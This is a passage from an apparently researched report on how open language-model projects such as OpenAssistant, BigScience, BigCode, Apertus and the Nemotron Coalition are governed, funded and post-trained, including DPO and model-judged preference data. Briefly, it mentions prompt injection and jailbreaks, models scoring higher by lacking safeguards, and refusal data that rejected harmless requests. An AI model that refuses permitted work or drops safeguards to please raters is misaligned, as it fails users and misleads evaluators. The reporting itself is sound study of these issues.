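The team concluded that moderation was effective. The deleted messages were worse on average in all six categories, but this doesn't show how much offensive text was left. If Detoxify's scores were accurate probabilities, there would be about 67 obscene messages among the deleted ones and about 410 among the retained ones. The second number is probably too high, because tiny scores on thousands of harmless messages add up. The team noted that scores were low even for deleted messages, many of which were removed for other reasons, such as bad grammar or factual errors.

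The final release includes a separate file of 19,296 messages that moderators deleted or reviewers rejected, so outsiders can check the moderation. This is rarely possible with a commercial model.

The project's guideline against writing requests that the assistant could only refuse probably did more to shape the models' safety than the deletions did. The project also told volunteers not to attempt jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. These guidelines kept harmful requests out of a public dataset and spared volunteers from reading them, but they also kept out most of the examples that could have taught a model to refuse. Volunteers did have to mark down replies that lacked adequate warnings, so the rankings may have taught the models some caution, but a model can include a warning and still answer a harmful request.

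The team recommended its models for academic research only. It warned that they might behave unsafely and were probably vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text a model reads. It urged researchers to examine a model's safety and bias thoroughly before using it, which left most of the safety testing to whoever downloaded the model.

The licences did not enforce this advice. OpenAssistant released its models based on Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open base models, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Its LLaMA-based models carried Meta's ban on commercial use and, like StableVicuna, required Meta's original files. Stanley wrote that the project's chat website would soon use a safety system called blade2blade, but such a system could protect only the website's visitors.

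### The missing comparison with ChatGPT

When it launched in April 2023, OpenAssistant said its models came close to GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The Decoder reported that the claim rested on a comparison by volunteers. According to heise online's *OpenAssistant*, the volunteers preferred a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 48.3% of the time, which is almost a tie.

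The article's author doubted that the models were so evenly matched. OpenAssistant refused fewer requests than ChatGPT, and people tend to prefer an answer to a refusal. A few unusually good answers also raised the average, and without them the figure fell to about 40%. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard criticised the claim on Twitter, and one of the main developers acknowledged that the evaluation measured only human preferences.

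The revised paper, which the team presented at NeurIPS later that year, leaves out the comparison. The team doesn't seem to have explained why, but these criticisms are the most likely reason, and the new benchmark results supported them. A later version of the Pythia model had an Elo rating of 997 against 1110 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which corresponds to winning about 34% of the time. On HumanEval, the Pythia model scored 0.10 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.72.

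The episode matters for safety as well as for the project's reputation. When people choose the answer they like better, a model can score higher because it lacks a safeguard. This could happen to any consortium that uses such comparisons to show that its model is as good as a commercial one.

It also slightly supports the idea that openness brings scrutiny. In his podcast interview, Kilcher sided with those who want to open-source as much as possible so that many people can look for risks, and said history had almost always proved them right. Outsiders quickly found the weakness in OpenAssistant's comparison. But they were criticising a draft paper, which the team could have published without releasing the model, and they were disputing its quality, not reporting a dangerous fault.

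### Why the project closed

Kilcher announced the end of OpenAssistant in a video on 24 October 2023. According to Willison's summary (2023, *YouTube*), the project had achieved something because other teams were already using its dataset, but the team could no longer justify the work of running the servers and handling moderation.

Users had noticed problems earlier. In a complaint on the project's GitHub page, *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, JuliaBonita blamed poor leadership and long silences. Another contributor replied that funding was hard to find and that nearly everyone involved was a volunteer with a job. Someone replying on the founders' behalf attributed the problems to their other obligations and a shortage of qualified people willing to take over.

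The slowdown in contributions supports the idea that enthusiasm had faded. The first dataset contains 161,443 messages collected over about 86 days, or nearly 1,900 a day. Over the next seven months the total rose by about 47,000, or fewer than 230 a day. Kilcher acknowledged in November that interest had waned, and said it had become harder for individuals to contribute to open AI now that giant companies and even governments were releasing models.

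A volunteer project doesn't have to pay raters, but it still needs people to moderate them and maintain the website, and those jobs are harder to split into one-minute tasks. OpenAssistant attracted thousands of raters in three months and then couldn't find enough people to manage the work. Other volunteer projects have organised themselves differently, so OpenAssistant alone can't show that such projects are bound to be short-lived.

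### What outlived it

According to *Open Assistant*, a page from the Swiss open-source conference DINAcon, the chatbot went offline, but the code and models remained available. Data collection stopped on 5 November 2023, and a volunteer added a notice about the final dataset to the project's GitHub page in January 2024. This second release has 208,584 messages, about 29% more than the first.

Kilcher considered the data the project's main success, since by then almost anyone could tune a model. Within weeks of the data's release, CarperAI had used it for StableVicuna. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst*, part of a reinforcement learning library, contains a function that downloads the data.

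In December 2025 the European Open Source AI Index still listed the weights, tuning data and training code of a Pythia-based OpenAssistant model as available, along with the text used to train Pythia. A tester can therefore trace that model from its first training text to its final tuning, which was never possible with StableVicuna. However, some online records of the training hardware have disappeared.

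After the project closed, the models stayed in circulation, but the moderators stopped removing bad messages from the data. NVIDIA's function downloads the April 2023 file, so anyone who uses it unchanged will miss whatever the volunteers added or corrected after that date.

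## How joint projects are governed: interviews and project records

CarperAI's partners contradicted one another about who would train their model, and OpenAssistant ran short of people to manage its volunteers. Both were problems of governance, meaning how a project settles who may take part and who makes decisions. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader view than these two cases, drawing on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia.

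### The 17 interviews

The researchers began by searching Hugging Face's records for text-generating models whose base model other people had adapted more than 100 times. They kept the 250 with the most downloads over the previous 30 days and ranked them by downloads and by the number of discussions on each model's page. Six of the 17 interviewees came from this list. They worked at AI Singapore, Meta, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and Cohere for AI, the non-profit arm of the startup Cohere.

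The list lacked the community-run projects the researchers knew about, which suggests that such models are rarely among the most used. The researchers therefore chose the other 11 interviewees themselves, from projects such as EleutherAI, BigScience and OpenGPT-X, and reached people by email and through personal contacts.

Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered how people collaborated on the model, why they took part and who made the decisions. One researcher labelled the themes in each transcript and a second checked the labels. The team sent its results to the interviewees so they could correct mistakes.

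Interviews like these can reveal unwritten arrangements, such as who is allowed to talk to a computing centre. They are a poor way to find out how common an arrangement is, particularly when the researchers have picked well-known projects that succeeded. CarperAI's 70-billion-parameter model was ineligible because nobody could download it. Developers may also remember their projects as more open than they were, and the researchers did not separately interview the volunteers and users who might have disagreed. Linåker and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. One of the four researchers works at Hugging Face, which organised BigScience and employs two of the interviewees.

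### Who has the last word

Linåker and colleagues sort the projects into five organisational models:

| Organisational model | Example | Who makes the final decision | How outsiders take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama | Meta | Mostly by adapting the model after release |
| One research institute | AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute | Mostly under contract |
| Several institutes under a grant | OpenGPT-X's Teuken-7B | The partners, under their agreement, with one institute leading | By becoming a partner with set tasks |
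| Volunteers backed by a non-profit | EleutherAI's Pythia | EleutherAI's core team | By joining its Discord server and taking on work |
| Volunteers backed by a company | BigScience's BLOOM | Hugging Face | By joining a working group |

Users of Llama can ask Meta for changes, but Meta can ignore their requests. AI Singapore belongs to the National University of Singapore. Most outside contributions to its models for Southeast Asian languages need a contract that sets out what each side will do. An interviewee there said partners often contributed far more than they had agreed to. AI Singapore depends on donors and partners for resources, which gives them some influence even without a vote.

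EleutherAI's core team makes the final decisions on two software libraries, one for training models and one for evaluating them, because a careless change could break the work of thousands of users. On smaller projects, volunteers organise themselves. When the staff have no time for a good idea, they may ask the person who proposed it to lead the work.

The categories in the table can overlap. Linåker and colleagues classify Aya, a multilingual model with more than 3,000 contributors, as backed by a non-profit in their results and as backed by a company in their discussion. Both descriptions fit because Cohere for AI, the non-profit research lab of the company Cohere, started the project.

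A project can have thousands of volunteers and still leave the important decisions to a few paid staff. This is mildly encouraging for McKeon-White's point about administration, since most of these projects have someone who could hold a model back. But the interviewees who defended central control mainly cited design consistency, contracts and getting things finished, not preventing misuse.

### BigScience

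BigScience began when an administrator of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, invited Hugging Face to test the machine under heavy load. Hugging Face then organised the joint development of the language model BLOOM, using computing subsidised by the French government. It first invited 200 to 300 selected people, then opened the project to others. One organiser described spending a lot of time looking beyond existing contacts, for example for people in South America. More than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries and 250 organisations eventually took part.

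The contributors divided into working groups. One compared two basic model designs, another experimented with letting the model retrieve information from outside sources, and a third worked on the hardware. Other groups handled data and the organisation of the project.

Only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, however. Most of its employees took part, 12 to 45 people worked on BigScience full-time, and the company's chief science officer had the final say. This must have given Hugging Face more power than its share of the contributors would suggest. Working groups could recommend experiments, but they depended on Hugging Face to request the computing time.

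An interviewee from EleutherAI thought BigScience had been a poor way to run a research project. They said governing by committee took a lot of work and time, and called committees "very inefficient ways to reach consensus". In their view, a group that has to guide the work of dozens of people ends up looking for compromise rather than agreement.

This is the impression of one person, who helps run an organisation that works differently. It is also hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's final say, since a project with a single decision-maker isn't governed purely by committee. Perhaps the working groups debated the many smaller choices about data and design, and the chief science officer decided only what they could not settle. Despite its inefficiency, BigScience finished and released BLOOM, while CarperAI's seven organisations never released the model they had promised.

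The organisers seem to have accepted part of the criticism. The interviewee who represented BigScience said its successor, BigCode, had learned from what went wrong. BigCode had more direction from the start and relied less on experimental working groups.

### BigCode's rules

BigCode built language models that write computer code. Harm de Vries of ServiceNow, a business software company, proposed the project to Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, and the two companies signed a research agreement that set the terms for bringing in others. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) gives the project's rules and costs.

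Applicants needed a professional research background and time to spare. Once accepted, they could join any working group or propose a new one, which needed the steering committee's approval. One person from each company led that committee. Members of a group first tried to settle disagreements among themselves, then turned to the group's leader, and went to the steering committee only as a last resort. By 4 May 2023 the project had 675 participants from 62 countries, about a third of them in the United States. The two companies' staff contributed the equivalent of six full-time jobs, and the organisers estimated that volunteers contributed at least as much.

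BigCode announced its plans on 26 September 2022, a few weeks before CarperAI's consortium did. In May 2023 it released StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter model that matched or beat an OpenAI coding model on various tests. Comparing the two projects is a little unfair to CarperAI, because its planned model was more than four times as large and needed an RLHF stage that StarCoder did not have.

BigCode's rules did the most for people whose work or personal details were in the training data. Programmers could look up whether the dataset included their code and ask for its removal, and 44 had done so by the time the team prepared StarCoder's data. Hugging Face also paid crowd workers $39,000 to mark names, passwords and other private information in 12,000 samples of code. The team used these labels to train a program that found and masked such details before StarCoder's training began.

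The project did less about misuse. Hughes and colleagues recognised that a code model could help people write malware, and that it might recommend insecure code to well-meaning users. Their main protection against malware was a licence that restricted how people could use the model. The project would remove malicious code from the dataset if someone reported it, but they named nobody to monitor use of the finished model and described no red-teaming.

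The governance card is more precise than most interviews, with dates, sums and a clear order for settling disputes. But Hughes and colleagues were describing their own project, and they did not record how often the steering committee broke a tie or whether anyone objected to the result.

### OpenGPT-X and its grant agreement

OpenGPT-X brought together ten German research centres, universities and companies to build a model for all 24 official languages of the European Union. A grant agreement fixed each partner's role. Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute, led the project, and the technical university in Dresden handled evaluation and the procedures for saving checkpoints, copies of a model partway through training. Other tasks covered computing infrastructure, data filtering and training.

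Under such an agreement, every partner knows its obligations to the others. If nobody has evaluated the model, it is clear who was responsible for evaluating it, whereas in CarperAI's consortium it would not have been.

The disadvantage is that partners have to divide up the work before they know what it will involve. An interviewee from Fraunhofer said he and his supervisor started the grant proposal in 2021, aiming to build an open model like GPT-3. OpenAI had not yet published InstructGPT, so RLHF could hardly have had a large role in the plan. Linåker and colleagues list no task specifically about tuning or safety, although partners could have handled tuning under training and safety under evaluation.

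Public money also creates pressure to publish. Taxpayers had paid for 800,000 hours of processor time to train Teuken-7B, and the Fraunhofer interviewee thought it was right to give something back. At the National Library of Norway, which builds Norwegian language models, an interviewee said the library releases whatever it is allowed to. This principle is reasonable for a publicly funded body, but it could make a finished model harder to withhold if late testing revealed a danger.

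### Why outsiders rarely take part in post-training

Linåker and colleagues divide a model's life into pre-training (which produces the base model), post-training (which includes RLHF) and reuse after release. They found the least outside participation in post-training, listing 4 ways to join in, compared with 23 for pre-training and 17 for reuse. These numbers count kinds of opportunity, so they are weak evidence of how many people took part or how much they did.

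Two of the four entries include an example. Hugging Face gave an unfinished version of SmolLM, its small language model, to several startups, which tested it to help the team decide whether to add new abilities. BAAI published the dataset it had used to tune its models, and within three months other developers had used it on more than 130 models. The other two entries, running public benchmarks and submitting results to public leaderboards, have no example.

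None of these examples is a safety test. BAAI's interviewee said the institute compares a tuned model with other open models and releases it if the results are good. This helps the institute avoid publishing a weak model, but a model can do well on ordinary benchmarks and still help someone commit a crime.

The interviews produced four main reasons for the lack of outside participation:

- Post-training needs scarce skills and a lot of computing.
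- Developers see their methods as a commercial advantage and don't want to share unfinished models.
- Teams change the model so quickly that it is hard to fit in advice from outside.
- There is no standard software for doing the work together.

The evidence for secrecy is the most direct. An interviewee at Ai2 said that developers treat pre-training and post-training as "a very closely guarded secret". Informal conversations were fairly easy to arrange, but formal collaborations were much harder. Ai2 publishes an unusual amount about its own models, so the interviewee was probably describing other organisations.

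The shortage of skills is also plausible. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation whose volunteers help build the Bielik models, leaves most of the training to an internal team. Its interviewee doubted that Poland had many more experts with the necessary skills, and thought involving 300 people would be inefficient. SpeakLeash starts from base models made by the French company Mistral AI, so the remark applies to adapting a model as well as to building one from scratch.

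The claim about software is weaker. Hugging Face's interviewee called TRL, the company's own library, more or less the standard choice for post-training. Outsiders have also contributed post-training code. Synth Labs, Castricato's company, built RLHF software for its own use on top of EleutherAI's training library, then worked with EleutherAI to add it to the public version.

The low count for post-training also depends on where the researchers drew the line between stages. They listed the work of Aya's volunteers under pre-training. But the project's first model started from a base model that Google had already trained, so the question-and-answer pairs the volunteers supplied were for supervised fine-tuning. SpeakLeash's community built applications for collecting human preferences. OpenAssistant, which was not among the 14 projects, got its demonstrations and rankings from volunteers.

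Outsiders contribute to post-training mainly by supplying data. The core team usually chooses which data to use, sets the training parameters and decides when the model is ready. Those choices may matter more for safety than the number of volunteers. A volunteer who gives a harmful reply a low rating can't tell whether the team will use that rating, or whether a much larger dataset that rewards helpfulness will outweigh it.

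Apart from copyright and data licensing, interviewees hardly mentioned safety or responsible development. Linåker and colleagues call this absence striking and recommend further research. The developers may still have done safety work, since the interviews were about collaboration, motives and governance, and a developer who was not asked about red-teaming had little reason to mention it. But interviewees said a lot about outsiders helping with languages, data and benchmarks. If outside safety testers had played a large part before release, some interviewees would probably have mentioned them.

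### The Nemotron Coalition

In March 2026, NVIDIA, a much richer sponsor, announced the Nemotron Coalition, in which it and eight selected partner companies would work on open models (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA and Mistral AI would develop a base model together, and the members would contribute data, evaluations and expertise to its post-training. The result would become the foundation of Nemotron 4, NVIDIA's next family of models.

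| Founding member | Planned contribution |
|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | Skills with images and other media |
| Cursor | Performance requirements from real use, and evaluation datasets |
| LangChain | Reliable use of tools and reasoning over long tasks |
| Mistral AI | Joint development of the base model |
| Perplexity | Experience in developing models and making them widely accessible |
| Reflection AI | Work on dependable open systems |
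| Sarvam | Models for speech and local languages |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Collaboration on data |

Some of these plans are vague. NVIDIA wrote in one place that members "will" contribute and in another that they "may". LangChain came closest to a testing role, promising to evaluate the models' capabilities and provide tools for observing AI agents that run on them. This work could help with safety, but it is mainly useful to people building products.

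NVIDIA controls the computing because the training runs on its cloud service. It also owns the Nemotron name and announces the releases. It promised to share the base model openly, but its announcement included no steering committee or procedure for settling disagreements. Mistral's role in training the base model probably gives it more influence than the other members have. Otherwise the coalition looks much like a company-led project with invited partners. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, the partners matter less as co-authors than for the momentum they give open models, whose success would keep NVIDIA's hardware in demand.

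The first Nemotron 4 model is not yet out. In October, Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, presented two new language models, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, but as additions to NVIDIA's own range. On 1 December, NVIDIA announced Nemotron 4 Super, built with the coalition's data and expertise and due in early 2027. The coalition had grown by the time of that announcement. Tom's Hardware lists Baseten, H Company, NAVER and Nous Research among the companies that helped with the model.

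No independent safety test of Nemotron 4 Super seems to be public, and most outsiders can't run one until NVIDIA releases the model. CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Salesforce have evidently had early access, since they reported gains in accuracy and speed, but their reports are about how well the model works for business customers.

However, NVIDIA has helped produce safety tests. On the day it announced Nemotron 4 Super, it released Model Risk Bench, which combines definitions of risks, tests for them and further training to reduce them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), NVIDIA developed it with Microsoft and members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that NVIDIA introduced in July and the Linux Foundation now oversees.

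Anyone can download the tests from GitHub. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, has also built the list of risks behind them into a public safety index, for which it sends models both harmful and legitimate requests. Using both kinds of request guards against the problem in OpenAssistant's comparison with ChatGPT, where a model could look better because it refused less. It also exposes models that appear safe only because they refuse too much.

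Some companies are involved in both the model and the tests. NVIDIA leads the coalition and helped define the risks, and Reflection AI is contributing to both projects. The tests can still be useful, especially since outsiders can inspect them, but good results on Model Risk Bench would be more convincing alongside results from tests that the coalition had no part in designing.

Two security companies, ReversingLabs and Veracode, joined the coalition in December; CrowdStrike was already a member. They will supply data and expertise to make open models better at cybersecurity. Veracode's founder, Chris Wysopal, hopes this will lead AI agents to write secure code from the start, which would address one of the dangers BigCode had identified. But a model that is better at finding weaknesses in software could help attackers as well as defenders. Supplying training data does not test for that risk,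 so someone would still need to do so before release.

NVIDIA may soon own Hugging Face, which organised BigScience and jointly led BigCode. It agreed to the purchase in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*, and Infosecurity Magazine still described the purchase as expected in December. NVIDIA has promised that Hugging Face will keep its name and remain open to other companies' models and hardware. The interviewee from Norway's National Library told Linåker and colleagues that competitors were willing to work together through the library because it could not favour any of them. Hugging Face may find it harder to bring rival companies together once one of them owns it.

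## Who supplies the compute, the data and the human judgements

The 2022 consortium planned to get its computing from Stability AI and its human judgements from Scale AI and Humanloop. Open projects still need a lot of computing, and many now get it from governments. They need far fewer human judgements because developers use other language models to compare answers.

Five projects give enough detail to show the change. Ai2 runs two of them: Tülu, a post-training recipe that it has applied to Meta's Llama models, and Olmo, a family of models it trains from scratch. Hugging Face makes SmolLM, a family of small models. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of 20 European research institutions, companies and computing centres.

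| Release | Computing | Post-training data | Source of preferences | What the project published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 405B (2025) | 256 processors | Public datasets and machine-written examples | GPT-4o | Weights, tuning data and code, but Meta never disclosed the base model's data |
| Olmo 3.1 32B (2025) | A dedicated cluster of 1,024 processors, and the US supercomputer Frontier | Dolci, Ai2's own collection, much of it machine-written | A large Qwen model's answers over a small one's, plus GPT judgements | Weights, checkpoints, data, code and logs |
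| SmolLM3 (2025) | Hugging Face, 384 processors | SmolTalk2, mostly machine-written | Tülu 3's preference data, and large Qwen over small Qwen | Weights, checkpoints, data and recipe |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer | 3.7 million text examples, plus images and speech | Scores from Qwen models | Weights, checkpoints, data, code and a charter of values |
| OpenEuroLLM Prelude 9B (2026) | Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy | None at release | None at release | Weights, checkpoints, code and most details of the data |

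Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Ai2 has released newer models than Olmo 3.1, but its latest suite consists of five small base models, which it presented in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026. Prelude is also a base model, though OpenEuroLLM promised a tuned version within weeks of its release.

### Computing and what its suppliers get in return

Olmo shows how much computing a fully documented model takes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors. At $2 per processor-hour, this cost $2.75 million. The base model took 47 days. Post-training took nine, partly because the team had to repeat each tuning stage with different settings to find which worked. The team then continued its best reinforcement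 learning run for another 21 days on 224 processors to make Olmo 3.1 Think, which would cost about $226,000 at the same price.

The $2.75 million excludes a large contribution of computing time from the US government. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the Olmo team also used about 4.9 million processor-hours on Frontier, a Department of Energy supercomputer, to generate and filter post-training data. That is more than three times the 1.4 million hours covered by the $2.75 million. The hours are not directly comparable, because Frontier's processors are older and the data also served smaller models. Still, a consortium that budgeted only for training would miss the major expense of preparing data.

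CSCS, which runs Alps, both supplies the computing for Apertus and helps develop it. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the return mainly as independence, meaning that Swiss institutions can study how a model works, keep control of their data and train their own engineers. The telecoms company Swisscom, which sells an AI platform to businesses, is a strategic partner of the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported four million downloads but only about 70 known deployments. One user can download a model many times, so this doesn't mean that millions of people are using it unseen, but the developers clearly know of only some of its uses.

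The European Union is paying for computing on a larger scale. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a grant of more than 10 million processor-hours on four public supercomputers. The project's budget is about 860 million Czech crowns (roughly €35 million), mostly from grants, according to Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi*. In return, the EU wants models for all its official languages that European companies and governments can run themselves.

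Even with the grant, the consortium still had to find more computing for its final models, its coordinator Jan Hajič said in OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026). The project's goal is multilingual, but while Prelude was still in training, OpenEuroLLM described Prelude's training text as about 80% English, code and mathematics, with the rest divided among 36 European languages.

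AMD Silo AI, owned by the chip maker AMD, co-leads OpenEuroLLM. LUMI, one of the four supercomputers, uses AMD's processors, so AMD presumably benefits when researchers write software that runs well on them. NVIDIA has a similar interest in the Nemotron Coalition.

The EU attaches conditions to some of its grants. In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). EUROPA may use up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's supercomputer network for a year. According to aicentral's *Sovereign Compute*, it had to commit to practising open science, covering all 24 official EU languages and complying with the EU's AI Act.

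Companies can also get time on public supercomputers. The French cloud provider OVHcloud used three of them to train its open model Olala mini, with computing time worth about €7 million, according to Alliancy's *OVHcloud entraîne Olala mini, son premier LLM maison*. The public gets the weights and a technical report, while OVHcloud gets a model for its own products and keeps the research team it built during the project.

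Cloud companies also supply their own machines. A German consortium trained its 2026 model, Soofi S, on Deutsche Telekom's cloud, which gives Telekom a well-known example to show its customers. Donated machines scattered across the internet are a rarer source. The startup Prime Intellect used them in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than most stages of training, because each machine can generate answers on its own and send them back. But Prime Intellect started from a finished Qwen model, so the donated machines did not have to train the base model.

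A compute supplier could help check misuse by refusing more time to a project that skips safety testing. The published conditions cover languages, openness and legal compliance, but not safety testing. OpenEuroLLM's Prelude was trained on a public machine and released with no safety filtering and no tendency to refuse requests. OpenEuroLLM warned people not to use it as a chatbot without further work. The grant agreements may set further conditions, but technical reports rarely reproduce them.

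### Direct preference optimisation

The form of RLHF that OpenAI used for InstructGPT needs a separate reward model. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need one. Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 all use DPO.

DPO starts from the goal of ordinary RLHF, which is to maximise an answer's score r(x, y) minus the drift penalty, β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ). This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model, π*, gives each answer the probability

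π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where exp is the exponential function and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because there are too many possible answers. But the equation can also be solved for the score:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between their scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both scores contain the same β log Z(x), and it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the gap into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

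loss = −log σ( β log( π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ) − β log( π(b | x) / π₀(b | x) ) )

This formula uses only the model in training and a frozen copy of its starting version. The model's own probabilities serve as the score, so there is no separate reward model to train.

For example, the model and its copy are identical before training, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training then makes the preferred answer four times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the logarithms become 1.39 and −0.69. With β set at 0.1, the gap between them multiplied by β is 0.21, and the loss falls to 0.59.

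DPO takes little compute because the model only calculates the probability of existing answers during training, without generating new ones. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what a model was trained on, ran DPO on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with eight processors. CarperAI typically needed about 100 to run PPO, although its models were at least ten times as large.

The weakness is that the model learns from answers it would not necessarily have written. OpenAssistant's team suspected a similar problem when its reward model, trained on volunteers' writing, had to judge a language model's answers. Xu and colleagues therefore also used an online version of DPO. In online DPO, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge picks the best and the worst, and the DPO loss is applied to that fresh pair. They compared the versions on the 8-billion-parameter Apertus,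 using two tests of whether a model follows precise instructions:

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| DPO on existing answers | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Existing answers hardly helped, but fresh ones helped a lot. This fits OpenAssistant's suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the two versions of DPO also used different judges. Online DPO isn't always enough by itself. On the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, it produced short, brittle answers until the team trained the model on existing pairs first.

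Online DPO also loses part of the original saving. It still doesn't require training a reward model, but a judge has to score every new answer, as the reward model used to.

### Ratings from other models

DPO needs pairs of answers, and the mathematics is the same whoever chose between them. For the existing pairs, Xu and colleagues collected answers from 24 models, the largest more than a thousand times the size of the smallest. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters scored each answer from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one and the lowest became the rejected one. Filtering left 245,898 pairs.

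Ettinger and colleagues on the Olmo team made some of their preference pairs without a judge. They used answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters as the preferred ones and answers from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion as the rejected ones. This relies on the larger model's answer usually being better. Even if neither answer is excellent, the model being trained can learn from the difference between them. The team also added pairs that GPT models had judged.

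The online stage for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus covered 242,688 prompts with eight answers each, so the judge scored about 1.9 million answers. The run took less than 12 hours on 144 nodes. If each node had four processors, as in a later Apertus run, that is under 7,000 processor-hours. At Ai2's price of $2 an hour, the run would cost less than $14,000, including the judge. In early 2023, open groups faced budgets of $100,000 to $1 million for human data. The estimate ignores salaries and failed experiments, but the saving is large enough to explain why the human raters disappeared.

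Developers who use another lab's model to judge answers or write training examples depend on that lab, and if the model is closed, its terms can limit how they use the output. Ai2 used OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to create most of a collection of about 229,000 examples that taught Olmo 3 to use software tools. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. It is debatable whether a non-profit's research model competes with OpenAI, but a company that wants to build a commercial product on the data would need to check whether the terms allow it.

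In 2023, Liesenfeld and colleagues pointed out that the Falcon models, which their developer offered for commercial use, contained data from Baize, a set of ChatGPT conversations that its creators had released only for research. They also noted that OpenAI had shut off its Codex model at three days' notice, which made at least 100 research papers harder to reproduce. A project that relies on a closed model as a judge runs the same risk.

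Xu and colleagues relied on open-weight models, including Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax from China and Gemma and GPT-OSS from the United States. They can keep running these models on Alps whatever the makers do later. But they also reused many datasets that other groups had assembled, so anyone who wanted to rule out any output from closed models would have to trace the origins of each dataset.

Users of open-weight models can't suddenly lose access to them, but they still need somebody to keep releasing good ones. Octave Klaba, OVHcloud's chief executive, gave this dependence as a reason for training Olala. In ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model*, he said his company "cannot simply rely on the generosity of certain labs" to keep publishing their models. Klaba had a product to promote, but his concern also applies to Apertus, which depends on other labs' releases.

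InstructGPT learned the preferences of about 40 contractors, while Apertus learned those of Qwen, a model Alibaba had shaped with data it has not published. The Swiss team released its prompts for the judge, the scored answers and the finished preference pairs, so outsiders can see how Qwen scored the answers. They can't find out why it scored them that way, or whose judgements it was trained on.

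The online judge had the even narrower task of scoring only helpfulness, because the team had found that the four scores were closely correlated. That is sensible on average, but a helpfulness score doesn't identify the rare answers that are helpful but dishonest or dangerous, which are the ones that matter for safety.

The Apertus team tried to add values of its own. It wrote a public Swiss charter, and in the last stage of training the 8-billion-parameter model, it used 8,354 prompts on sensitive subjects. The model answered each prompt. Qwen, a Chinese model, then interpreted the charter by reading it alongside each answer and writing advice on how to follow it more closely. The training moved the Apertus model towards the probabilities it would have given if it had seen that advice.

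Apertus followed the charter better when it criticised its own answers than when Qwen was the judge, winning 73.2% of comparisons rather than 67.4%. But it also lost about 3% on mathematics, and the team chose Qwen. The team left the charter stage out of the released 70-billion-parameter model because the model's abilities had dropped in trials. They later traced the drop to a mismatch in how two training runs had split text into tokens.

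Charter scores had already risen by more than 20 points in both models during the preference stage, when the online judge was scoring only helpfulness. Helpful answers may naturally satisfy much of the charter. The test may also reward generally good answers more than specifically Swiss values.

Safety data taken from another developer can contain faults. The Apertus team used an NVIDIA dataset meant to teach models when to refuse, and found that some of its answers rejected harmless requests while others helped with dangerous ones. The team could find and fix these faults only because NVIDIA had published the data. It had a safety version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS write new answers and a Qwen model check them, which meant that OpenAI partly decided what a Swiss public model should refuse.

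Projects also reuse each other's preference data. The Swiss team behind Apertus took the prompts for its preference stage from Ai2's Dolci but discarded the original answers and labels. OpenEuroLLM has published translations of Dolci with 5.4 million instruction examples and 3.3 million preference pairs, along with trial models that appear to use them. It hasn't said whether it will tune Prelude on this data. If it does, judgements that Qwen and GPT models made about English answers will shape Prelude's responses in many European languages.

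### Rewards from automatic checks

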